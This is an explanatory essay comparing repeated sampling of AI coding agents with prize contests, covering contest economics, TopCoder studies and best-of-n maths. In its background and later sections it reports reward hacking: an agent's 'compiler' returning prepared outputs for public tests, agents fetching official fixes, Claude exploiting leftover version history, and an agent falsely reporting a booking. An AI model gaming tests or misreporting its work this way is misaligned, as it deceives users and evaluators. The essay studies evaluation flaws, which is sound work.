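# Sampled agent attempts and prize contests: where the analogy holds and where it fails

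## Prizes, samples and graders: the background

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Each step is partly random, so two runs on the same task rarely end the same way. People therefore often run an agent several times and keep the result that scores best. This resembles a prize contest because there are many entries and one winner. How far the resemblance goes depends on whether the entries respond to the reward for winning.

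Suppose a web shop charges the wrong shipping fee whenever an order ships from two warehouses. The company writes forty tests, each an example order with the correct fee. It publishes the faulty program and the tests, and offers 1,000 dollars for the repair that passes the most tests, with ties going to the faster program. Ten programmers enter, and each knows about the prize and the nine others. Anna works on the repair for three evenings. Ben sees a well-known name among the entrants and quits halfway through. Carl, short of time, writes a program that recognises the forty example orders and returns a stored fee for each.

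Now the company gives the same task to one AI agent ten times. Every run starts from the same instructions and a fresh copy of the faulty program, and ends with a repaired version. The company runs its forty tests on all ten versions and installs the one that scores highest. One of the ten may well contain Carl's trick.

Running a coding agent several times on the same task and choosing one result is ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Command line options*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, lists a "best-of-N" setting that runs one to four attempts at a task. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, which presented the feature as a way to explore several solutions and pick the best. Researchers use more attempts. The group Stanford Scaling Intelligence drew ten candidate repairs for each problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark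 built from real software issues. It kept the three that passed the most model-written tests, then ran a separate selection step to choose one.

### Policy, attempt, grader

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one. An agent's run is a long chain of these draws, interspersed with the tools' output, so every way of handling the task has some probability, whether it is a careful repair, a sloppy one, or the forty stored fees. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over complete runs, given a task. It depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.

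An attempt is one complete run, ending in a result that someone can score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it a "trial" in its testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on checking the work of coding agents, uses "trajectory". In chat model training, an attempt is usually a single answer, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a completion sampled from the policy.

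The grader is whatever scores the attempts. Here it is a set of forty tests, but it could also be a second language model with a list of criteria, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), or a person reading the code. A grader may look at the record of the run or only at its end result, and the two can differ. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

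True quality is how well an attempt does what the person wanted, whatever the grader's score. The shop wants correct fees on next year's orders. Nobody can measure that today, so the company measures forty examples. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a gap between score and true quality is unavoidable, because every grader is a proxy for what people want, and people often cannot state what they want until a counterexample shows what they left out. Perhaps nobody at the company thought of an order from three warehouses. A score can also understate true quality. Anthropic reports that one grader expected 96.124991… and marked down "96.12", and that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after finding a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution.

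A gamed attempt scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grader, without doing the task. Carl's program is an example, because it earned full marks without a working calculation. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, describes a real case in which an agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent's "compiler" recognised the public test inputs and returned outputs prepared in advance, so it did well on the public tests and failed the hidden ones. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which *Multi-step SWE* (2026) defines as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task.

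Plenty of bad work scores well without being gamed. *SpecBench* also describes database programs that handle each kind of query correctly but break when one query combines several kinds. The agent had built the features one at a time, and the tests checked them the same way. That is poor engineering, but it is an attempt at the job. The Qwen Team distinguishes ordinary false passes, which arise passively from thin tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet. "Actively" is an awkward word here because it is disputed whether a sampled attempt does anything in order to win. It is safer to use "gamed" to describe the work and leave the motive open. In this sense, Carl's program and a run that ends in identical code are both gamed, however each came about.

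### Ten runs of one model

Anna, Ben and Carl differ in skill, spare time and how much they need the money, while the ten runs have the same weights and prompt. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a version of the procedure that varies two things between attempts, the random seed and the agent's working folder.

The runs are also independent, meaning that nothing in one depends on what happens in another. *EnvACE* (2026), a paper on agents that rehearse a task before acting, describes a parallel mode and a sequential mode. Parallel rehearsals are independent samples because they all start from the same context and feedback on one never reaches the others. Sequential rehearsals are not independent, since each has the earlier ones, with comments, as part of its input. Some systems give up independence on purpose. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel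 Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare separate agents with small teams whose members share a forum for notes. Teammates' attempts therefore depend on one another, though separate teams remain independent. Independence can also fail by accident. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials, and it advises starting every trial from a clean environment.

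*SWE-VERIFIER* points out that selection among complete attempts happens after all of them have ended, so it cannot guide any action within them. The winner also receives nothing. The company installs its files, deletes the other nine sets, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The randomness in sampling does not give each run its own goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on what would count as evidence of deception in a model, notes that training and inputs determine a model's response, while sampling affects which response appears and supplies no objective. If the runs tend to chase test scores, the policy had that tendency before the first run began.

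The forty tests sit in the agent's folder, so the agent can run them halfway through and rewrite its code until they pass. This is common in practice. The agents that Wang and colleagues study, for example, can call the scorer throughout a twelve-hour session. The code then depends on the test output, because the agent reads that output during the run. The later comparison with nine other runs still cannot affect the code.

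### The three arrangements

In a contest, an organiser announces a prize and a rule for awarding it, and people decide whether to enter and how hard to work. In economic models of contests, such as those that *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) reviews, contestants generally choose their effort strategically, in response to the contest's design. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a set of efforts at which no contestant would gain by changing their own.

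Best-of-n sampling draws n independent attempts from one policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The shop's second procedure is an example, with n equal to ten. Lambert stresses that best-of-n sampling does not modify the underlying model. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, class it among the methods that use more computation on a task without changing the weights.

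Training on winners begins the same way, but the developer then trains the model to imitate the attempts that the grader accepts, so later attempts come from a changed policy. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or expert iteration when the developer repeats the cycle.

### A test for responding to an incentive

An agent's behaviour responds to an incentive if the distribution of its attempts changes when the prize, the number of rivals or the grading rule changes. For most purposes, we can ask whether this happens instead of whether the agent wants to win, which is hard to settle.

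The idea behind this test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would keep its shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that has set its price to maximise profit would change it if customers became more price-sensitive and the firm knew about it. Observing only the blocked pipe or the profitable price is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so one has to change something and see what follows.

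The company could change how the programmers compete by raising the prize to 5,000 dollars, admitting ninety more entrants, or keeping the tests secret. The strength of the rivals matters as well as their number. In the model of shortlisted contests in *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026), those who make the shortlist face stronger opponents and so perceive more intense competition. If the company decided to run the agent a hundred times instead of ten, the fourth run would still have the same chance of ending in any given repair.

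The comparison has to be between distributions, because any two runs differ by luck. It also has to include the losing attempts. The best of a hundred runs will usually outscore the best of ten even though the typical run is no better, so a customer who receives only the winning repair could easily mistake more tries for greater effort.

A larger prize can affect a firm's effort only if the firm knows about it. A programmer who never hears that the prize has gone up will not work harder for it, but this does not show that programmers are indifferent to money. Telling a model about the prize means changing its input, which is one of the things its behaviour depends on. The test therefore has two cases. If the company changes the prize in its own books but changes nothing that reaches the agent, the distribution of attempts stays the same by construction. If the company writes into the prompt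 that the best of ten repairs will earn a reward, the distribution may shift, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

Researchers who study people can sometimes use a natural experiment. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) examines a platform where members submit ideas for prizes and rate each other's submissions. The study compares members' behaviour in the six months before and after the platform changed its prize money, and uses a false date of change as a check.

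Even a clear shift in such data has more than one possible cause, since a bigger prize may draw in different people. In labour economics, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) tests a theory which predicts that when a firm starts paying by the piece, output per worker will rise and the firm will attract abler workers. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (2021), a study of primary schools in Rwanda, separates the incentive effect from the selection effect. The incentive effect is the difference that a change of contract makes with the group of recruits held fixed, and the selection effect is the difference between groups of recruits under the same contract.

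### Where a change can occur

Sampled attempts need a similar separation, with one more place to check. For example, the company might discover that its tests ignore orders from three warehouses and add five tests that cover them.

The new rule may change the attempt itself. Anna reads the five tests before she starts and writes different code. The agent may also write different code if the company puts the tests in the agent's folder. If the company withholds the tests, the ten runs come from the same distribution as before.

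The rule may instead change which attempt the company delivers. Suppose ten runs are finished, and run 3 won under the old tests with forty stored fees. When the runs are rescored on forty-five tests, run 3 falls behind run 7, which calculates fees properly. Neither program has changed, but the company now gets a program that doesn't game the tests, so from the outside the agent seems to have changed its behavior. This resembles the economists' selection effect, except that employers and workers sort themselves before the work begins, while the company sorts finished work.

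Finally, the rule may change the policy that produces later attempts. If the company trains the model to imitate run 7, next month's runs come from a new distribution. If it had kept the old tests and trained on run 3, it would have taught the model to store answers. People also carry lessons forward. After losing to Carl, Ben may bring stored fees to the next contest, but he can also change his mind during the current one.

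Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction with a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. On their definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They treat trained policies the same way. The training process adapts when actions have different effects, but the policy it produces generally does not once it is frozen.

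## How a prize changes what contestants do

If the web shop raises its prize to 5,000 dollars, Anna may plan five evenings of work instead of three. Her nine rivals also hear about the increase, and her best level of effort depends on how hard she expects them to work. In the simplest contest, finding the equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra.

### Effort in the simplest contest

If we measure effort by what it costs the contestant in dollars, and each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, then someone who supplies $20 of a $100 total has a 20 percent chance of winning. The contest works like a raffle in which each dollar of effort buys one ticket.

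Write V for the prize, e for one contestant's effort and R for the combined effort of the rivals. The contestant's expected gain is

V × e / (e + R) − e.

More effort pays as long as the next unit adds more than 1 to the expected prize. The expected prize grows at the rate V × R / (e + R)², so the contestant stops where

V × R / (e + R)² = 1.

If there are n contestants, all alike, they all choose the same effort e*. The rivals then supply (n − 1)e* between them and the total is ne*. Putting these into the condition gives

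e* = V × (n − 1) / n².

For a prize of 100, the formula gives these values:

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each contestant's effort falls as more people join because an extra unit of effort then adds less to the chance of winning. When two contestants each supply 25, one more unit lifts a contestant's chance from 50 to about 51 percent, which is worth roughly the 1 dollar it costs. If three more people join, also at 25 each, the same extra unit lifts the chance from 20 to only 20.6 percent, worth about 63 cents. Everyone therefore cuts back to 16, where the last unit is again worth what it costs. Some rivalry is still necessary, since the formula gives zero for a single contestant, who can win with the least possible effort.

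Each contestant's effort is proportional to the prize. In the shop's contest, ten programmers competing for 1,000 dollars would each supply 90 dollars' worth of work, or 450 dollars' worth if the prize were 5,000. If ninety more people entered and the prize stayed at 1,000, each would supply less than 10 dollars' worth. The larger prize and the added entrants both have incentive effects, since they change how hard the same people work.

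Each extra entrant raises total effort, but the shop installs only one repair. If quality depended on effort alone, the shop would do better with a repair from one of two people working at 25 than from one of ten working at 9. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, reach the same conclusion in a richer model, where contestants differ in ability and the organiser can shortlist the ablest. To get the highest single effort, the organiser should admit two people and give the whole budget to the winner. The advantage over admitting everyone grows with the logarithm of the number who registered. When the field is large, even an organiser who wants the greatest total effort should admit no more than about 32 percent of it.

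### Adding luck

Quality depends on luck as well as effort. A programmer who spends one evening on the shipping problem may happen to open the right file first. The more people try, the more likely it is that at least one of them gets lucky, even if nobody works harder. This gain in the best result, which comes only from more independent tries, is called the parallel path effect.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, combine the two effects in one model. A firm posts a problem, outside solvers work on it, and the quality of a solution is the sum of the solver's expertise, a return on effort, and chance. In this model, the balance between the two effects depends on the kind of problem.

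In what they call a trial-and-error project, a solver runs many experiments and submits the best result. Their example is a search for a pill that reduces grey hair. Every experiment is equally likely to be the best, so a solver's chance of winning is their share of the experiments. This is the same as in the raffle, and the equilibrium has the same form. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per experiment, two solvers run 25 each and ten solvers run 9 each, so the firm gets the best of 90 experiments instead of the best of 50. Each solver does less, but the best result improves because it makes no difference to the firm who ran which experiment. For the same reason, a firm that can run experiments as cheaply as the solvers gains nothing by holding a contest, since it can run all 90 itself. Someone who samples an agent repeatedly is doing something close to this.

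In an ideation project, such as the design of a new ring binder, each solver submits one piece of work, and its success depends partly on luck because of the firm's taste. When more solvers enter, each puts in less effort, which lowers the quality of every entry. Suppose quality rises with the logarithm of effort, and luck carries the same weight as effort. Going from two solvers to ten then lowers the expected quality of a typical entry by 1.02 points. But the best of ten entries is on average 2.30 points better than the typical one, compared with 0.69 points for the best of two. That difference of 1.61 points is larger than the 1.02 points lost to lower effort, so the firm's best entry improves by 0.59 points on average.

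Terwiesch and Xu prove that for both kinds of project, a firm that cares only about the best solution should let everyone in. If it cares only about the average, open entry is not optimal for any kind of project they consider. They give the example of a research department, which would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ones, whereas a sales department would prefer 101 good salespeople. The shop is like the research department, as long as it can use its tests to identify the outstanding repair.

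### Rivals in the TopCoder data

These effects are hard to measure in real contests, because a contest with many entrants usually differs from a small one in other ways, such as its prize or its problem. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses a setting that removes most of these differences. TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, held roughly weekly events in which several hundred people had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Automatic tests checked each program, and a correct program earned more points the faster its author finished it.

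TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20. Everyone in the same division got the same problems, but people competed for prizes and rank mainly within their own room, where they could see their rivals' names and skill ratings. Room sizes varied because the number of entrants was rarely an exact multiple of 20 and some people who had registered did not turn up. These no-shows did not know the problems or their rivals when they stayed away, so their absence should be unrelated to how hard a room was. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for differences in the skill ratings of the people in each room.

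The data cover 9,661 such room contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007, all from the stronger of TopCoder's two divisions. Nearly all the rooms held 15 to 20 people. A typical room averaged 283 points, and each added rival lowered the average by about five, so a room of 20 would average about 25 points less than a room of 15.

After the programming phase, contestants could try to break each other's programs. Scores from before these challenges fell by the same amount in larger rooms, so the drop is not explained by more people looking for faults. Reduced effort is a reasonable inference from the scores, given how the rooms were formed, but Boudreau and colleagues did not observe effort directly. Since everyone had the same 75 minutes, any change in effort must have been in concentration rather than time.

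The best score in the room fell by only 0.88 points per added rival. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the data would also fit a gain of two points or a loss of nearly four. Other strong scores fell sharply, by more than nine points per rival at the 90th percentile. In a larger room, the winning score is the best of more tries, but each try tends to be worse, and in these contests the two effects roughly cancelled.

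The effects did not cancel out for every kind of problem. TopCoder's designers tagged each problem with the areas of knowledge it drew on, and about half drew on only one. These problems usually have a standard solution method. One asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overlapping bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. It is easy for anyone who knows the right mathematical series, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combine areas are less predictable. One about passing and scoring in basketball mixed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a program and 47 passed.

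On single-area problems, each added rival lowered the average score by 8.1 points and the best score by 5.5. On problems that combined several areas, each added rival lowered the average by only 2.3 points and raised the best score by 2.2. When everyone knows the method, another contestant mostly duplicates the same solution and discourages the rest, but an added contestant may bring the right method when nobody knows which one will work.

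The smaller fall in the average is more surprising because it means uncertainty also weakened the incentive effect. Boudreau and colleagues had no firm prediction about this, but they suggest that leaders who cannot be sure of winning may have less reason to relax. A repair to a shipping-fee calculation probably resembles the card problem, so the shop might get a slightly worse winner by opening its contest to a crowd.

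### Stronger contestants and smaller prizes

The simple formula treats all contestants as equals. Terwiesch and Xu allowed for unequal expertise in part of their analysis and concluded that everyone reduces effort when more people enter. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found mistakes in that analysis. A new entrant lowers everyone's chance of winning but also raises the best performance each contestant is likely to face from the others, so an expert who expects to win may have to work harder to stay ahead. In a dissertation on such contests, Korpeoglu (2015) concludes that open entry is the organiser's best choice more often than earlier work suggested.

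The same pattern appears at TopCoder. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 people in 755 contests with cash prizes and estimated how contestants at each skill level responded to added rivals. The weakest hardly responded, since they had little chance of winning anyway. Those in the middle did worse with more rivals. Only the most skilled, about 5 percent of the observations, did better. The average decline of five points per added rival combines these different responses.

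The direction of the effect among top contestants is better supported than its size, so how much an organiser gains from it is less certain. Using a model fitted to the data, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti calculate that enlarging a room from 14 to 25 people would lower the mean score by 41 points and raise the maximum by 386, or about 35 points per added rival. By contrast, the maximum scores in the 2011 study barely moved. The calculation also extends beyond the room sizes in the data, which ran from 15 to 20.

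Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests paid cash, and its executives told the researchers that they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes. In the contests without cash, each added rival still lowered the average score by nearly six points. Both observations are difficult to reconcile with the formula, in which a contest without a prize produces no effort.

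Contestants competed for more than cash. TopCoder published everyone's rating, and firms such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some applicants to obtain one. Top members also took it personally when they lost. V must therefore include everything that depends on winning, and cash may be a small part of it. If winning is worth 1,000 dollars to someone and only 100 of that is cash, doubling the cash raises both the value of winning and the predicted effort by 10 percent. The model that Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti fitted to the cash contests also suggests that cash was not the only motive. It assigns value to finishing fifth and tenth, although only the top two places paid money, and it predicts a score of 138 points even for someone with nothing to gain from their rank.

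The executives' remark is only weak evidence that cash has no effect. It is an impression, and the 2011 study could not test it, because comparing rooms within the same event removes any difference between events that paid and those that did not. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti cite earlier research in which higher prizes led to better performance. The TopCoder data are stronger evidence that contestants respond to rivals, with or without money at stake.

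### Choosing what kind of work to do

So far contestants have chosen only how much to work, except Carl, with his forty stored fees, who also chose what to work on. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who divide their effort between two activities. Creative effort is original problem-solving, and it raises the score more for able contestants. Mechanistic effort follows known rules and raises every contestant's score by the same amount. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the score.

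Qiu and colleagues' main example is the machine-learning contest, in which people compete to build the program that makes the most accurate predictions on a set of test data. A contestant can study the problem to find out what drives the outcome, or try hundreds of settings of a standard program and submit whichever scores best on the data at hand, even if it will do no better on future data. They call the second approach benchmark hacking when it serves only to win under the contest's rules.

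Comparing each contestant with the same person working alone isolates the effect of competition. Someone working alone still benefits from a good score, for example through reputation, but has no prize to win. A contestant manipulates if the contest leads them to put in more mechanistic effort and no more creative effort than they would have alone. In equilibrium, the least able contestants manipulate, while more able ones increase their creative effort and often their mechanistic effort too.

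The model also implies that steeper prizes, with larger gaps in reward between one rank and the next, reduce the range of people who manipulate, even though a larger reward for a high score would seem to make inflating it more tempting. This happens because tuning has diminishing returns. Suppose a weak contestant's first hour of tuning adds 5 points, the second 3 and the third 1, while an hour of original work would add 2. Without a prize, they might work for one hour and spend it tuning. A modest prize makes a second hour worthwhile, and they spend that on tuning too, which is manipulation. A steep prize makes a third hour worthwhile, and they spend it on original work because that now adds more than further tuning would.

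Better AI tools have the opposite effect, because they raise the return on mechanistic effort. Beyond some level of AI capability, even the most able contestants in the model do only mechanistic work, and scores no longer indicate ability.

Qiu and colleagues compare their model with data from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,350 publicly shared programs from contests between 2010 and 2021. Contestants whom Kaggle ranks as experts used an average of 1.87 creative techniques, compared with 0.85 for the others. Within the same contest, the gap shrinks to about 0.4 but remains statistically significant, while the use of mechanistic techniques does not differ measurably. The counts are rough, since a stronger language model agreed with only 63 percent of the "creative" labels when it checked them.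 The researchers used the stronger model's labels where the two differed.

These figures support the assumption that able people do more creative work. They do not show that competition causes manipulation, because every program came from a contest, with no comparison group of people working alone. The researchers also did not test whether steeper prizes reduce manipulation.

Whether the proposed remedy works also depends on the kind of manipulation. Tuning raises a score by less and less, so a contestant who wants a much higher score must eventually do something else. Carl's trick, however, earns full marks on all forty tests for perhaps an hour's work, and it may well win the tie-break for speed, since looking up a stored fee is quicker than calculating one. Carl would still have no reason to write a real calculation if the prize rose to 5,000 dollars, but he would if the shop announced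 that it would score the entries on tests nobody has seen.

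## What best-of-n sampling does with attempts that cannot choose

Secret tests would give Carl a reason to write a real calculation, but they do not change an agent's attempts if its input does not mention them.

### The procedure

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a setting in which the user can draw an attempt from the policy, independently of all earlier draws, and get its score from the grader. Best-of-n sampling combines these two operations.

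1. Fix the input x, which consists of the task, the instructions and the agent's starting files.
2. Draw an attempt y from the policy π(y | x), which gives each possible attempt its probability for that input.
3. Repeat the draw, with the same x and fresh randomness, until there are n attempts.
4. Ask the grader for the score of each attempt.
5. Deliver the attempt with the highest score and discard the others.

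The prize does not appear in any of these steps, and n appears only in step 3, where it determines when the user stops drawing. The probability π(y | x) depends on the model's weights and on x, so neither the prize nor n can affect an attempt unless the user writes it into the instructions.

A prize also has no effect if it enters through the scores. Suppose the shop raises the value of each passed test from 10 dollars to 20. Every attempt's value doubles, but the order stays the same. Sriraman and Block note that multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves the selected attempt unchanged.

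### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent's scores on one task follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About two-thirds of its attempts then score between 40 and 60. The expected best score is

50 + 10 × aₙ,

where aₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Attempts | Expected best score | Expected average of all attempts |
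|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 50 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 50 |

The table is the same whether the prize is 1,000 dollars or 5,000. The best score rises through the parallel path effect alone, and no loss of effort offsets it. The gains shrink quickly. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 9.7 points for 90 more runs, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 7.3 points for 900 more.

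The spread of the scores matters as much as the number of attempts. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, the best of 100 would average only 55.0. Wang and colleagues saw this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which scored high on their tasks but varied little from run to run, so more runs added little.

The formula fits some of their measurements better than others. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single runs of a smaller model averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts 70.3 for the best of ten runs, and the measured value was 69.1. It does much worse on an advertisement-placement task with a mean of 62.0 and a standard deviation of 17.9, where it predicts about 107 for the best of 100 runs, although the maximum score is 100. Some runs failed badly, which widened the spread without making high scores more likely.

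### The distribution of the winner

Let f(y) be the probability density of a single attempt's score, and F(y) the probability that an attempt scores y or less. The winner scores y or less only if all n attempts do. Because the attempts are independent, the probability of this is F(y)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winning score:

n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(y).

Best-of-n sampling multiplies the original density by a weight that depends only on how an attempt ranks among the policy's possible attempts. With ten draws, a median attempt has a weight of 10 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.02, so it is about fifty times less likely to be delivered than to be the result of a single run. An attempt at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.9. The weight cannot exceed n, so ten draws cannot make any attempt more than ten times as likely. An attempt that the policy never produces still has probability zero.

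By the same reasoning, if the user drew an eleventh attempt, each of the eleven would be equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten would beat it ten times out of eleven. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this win rate, n/(n + 1) for n attempts, is the highest possible. Ties can lower it.

### How far selection moves the output

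A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the delivered output and the policy's ordinary output. Here it is the average, over winning attempts, of the logarithm of the weight. The logarithm of n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) × log F(y), and log F(y) averages −1/n over the winners. The divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives the divergence in nats: 0.19 for two attempts, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred. The spread of the scores does not matter, because selection uses only their order. OpenAI uses this divergence to measure the amount of optimisation applied in a post on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Its models typically reached around 10 nats when trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calculates that best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000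 draws to match that.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With ten draws, best-of-n sampling returns the good output 1,023 times out of 1,024. Selection can at most double the good output's initial probability of one half, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

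The derivation above assumed continuous scores, so that no two draws tie. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when every possible output has its own score and is unlikely enough that n draws would rarely repeat one. Long agent runs rarely repeat exactly, but their scores often do, because forty tests allow only 41 different scores. If several runs pass all forty tests and the user picks one of them at random, that choice moves the output no further from the policy.

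### The same changes in a contest and in sampling

The table below compares the raffle-like contest, which has a prize of 100, with the sampling example. It covers the case where contestants learn of each change and the agent's input stays the same.

| Change | Each contestant's work | Winner of the contest | Each sampled attempt | Selected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize doubles | Effort doubles | Better, if effort improves quality | Same distribution | Same distribution |
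| n grows from 2 to 10 | Effort falls from 25 to 9 | Better or worse, depending on the role of luck | Same distribution | Expected score rises from 55.6 to 65.4 |
| The grading rule changes | Contestants adapt their work to the new rule | Someone who worked with the new rule in mind | Same distribution | Possibly a different one of the finished attempts |
| One entrant is much stronger | The others may cut back or quit | Usually the strong entrant | The other attempts keep their distribution | Expected score rises |

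The last row is easiest to understand with two contestants. If one can do four times as much work per dollar as the other, each spends only 16 dollars on effort, instead of the 25 each would spend if they were evenly matched. The stronger one can ease off because it still wins 80 percent of the time, and the weaker one spends less because extra effort adds less to its chance of winning.

The equivalent in sampling is to replace one of the ten attempts with one from a stronger model. If that model's scores average 70 with the same spread, the expected best score rises from 65.4 to 72.5. The other nine still average 50.

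### Which contest advice no longer applies

An organiser who wants the highest individual effort has a reason to limit the number of contestants. Liu and colleagues prove that in a contest with k prizes, admitting more than k + 1 people lowers the effort of everyone already admitted. In their model, a prize for last place also reduces everyone's effort. Both results depend on contestants anticipating what they stand to gain.

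Sampled attempts give the user no such reason to keep n small. Adding an eleventh run does not reduce the effort in the first ten, and the user keeps those ten results, so the highest score cannot fall. Advice about how large the prize should be, or how to divide it among the leading entries, does not apply either, because sampled runs do not adjust their effort in response to a prize. The advice to let everyone in still holds when only the best result matters, and the reason is simpler than in a contest because the extra tries cause no loss of effort.

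A user still has to pay for every run. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks for agents. One run per task solved 59.2 percent of the tasks and cost $30.55 in total. Three runs per task, with an automatic selector, solved 64.0 percent and cost $91.65.

Regularly removing old tool output from the agent's context gave a better result for less money. Three runs cost 58.01 dollars and solved 69.7 percent of the tasks. Part of the improvement came from better individual attempts, since a single run with the shortened context solved 61.4 percent. Shortening the context changes what the model reads at each step, so unlike drawing more attempts, it can change the distribution they are drawn from.

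A flawed grader is another reason to limit n, because more draws also give it more chances to pick a bad attempt.

### Mistakes that all the samples share

Suppose the shop's fee table lists weights in pounds and the model reads them as kilograms in every run. Even a thousand runs would then produce only programs with the wrong fees. Among ten programmers, one might notice that the weights are in pounds. Extra entrants seem to have helped in this way on TopCoder's less predictable problems.

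If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p over many tasks is not enough to predict the gain from extra attempts. An agent with a 50 percent chance on every task would solve 99.9 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average, but it would still solve only 50 percent of them in ten attempts.

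This is how samples can be independent and still share their errors: a failed run is a sign that the task is hard for this model and that its other runs will probably fail too. *Model Capability Dominates*, a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for what this costs when the user takes the most common answer of N attempts: *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) counts them as only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

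independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

Best-of-n sampling loses less, because it needs only one good attempt instead of a majority, but it still loses something. Suppose the standard deviation of 10 in the earlier example came from scores on many tasks, and 30 percent of the variance reflected differences between the tasks. Repeated runs benefit only from the variation within a task, so the best of 100 would average 71.0 instead of 75.1.

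Benchmark results show the same limit. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use the term "blind spots" for cases in which the model has no chance of producing a useful attempt. They ran a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0 percent of the problems, and sixteen attempts raised this to only 79.2 percent. This does not prove that the remaining problems are blind spots, because a problem that the model solves once in a thousand runs would probably also go unsolved in sixteen attempts.

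For weaker models, even the first few extra attempts can add little. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did only slightly better on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with sixteen attempts than with one.

*Model Capability Dominates* reports that trying to make attempts differ more by giving each one a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not work for its mathematics problems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research on people in which a similar approach, asking one person to reconsider from a different premise, helped somewhat. The same research found that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging the guesses of different people.

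Using several models is closer to inviting several people, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated. The correlation is substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Five leading models are therefore likely to provide less variety than five models with unrelated errors would.

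### The best attempt available and the one selected

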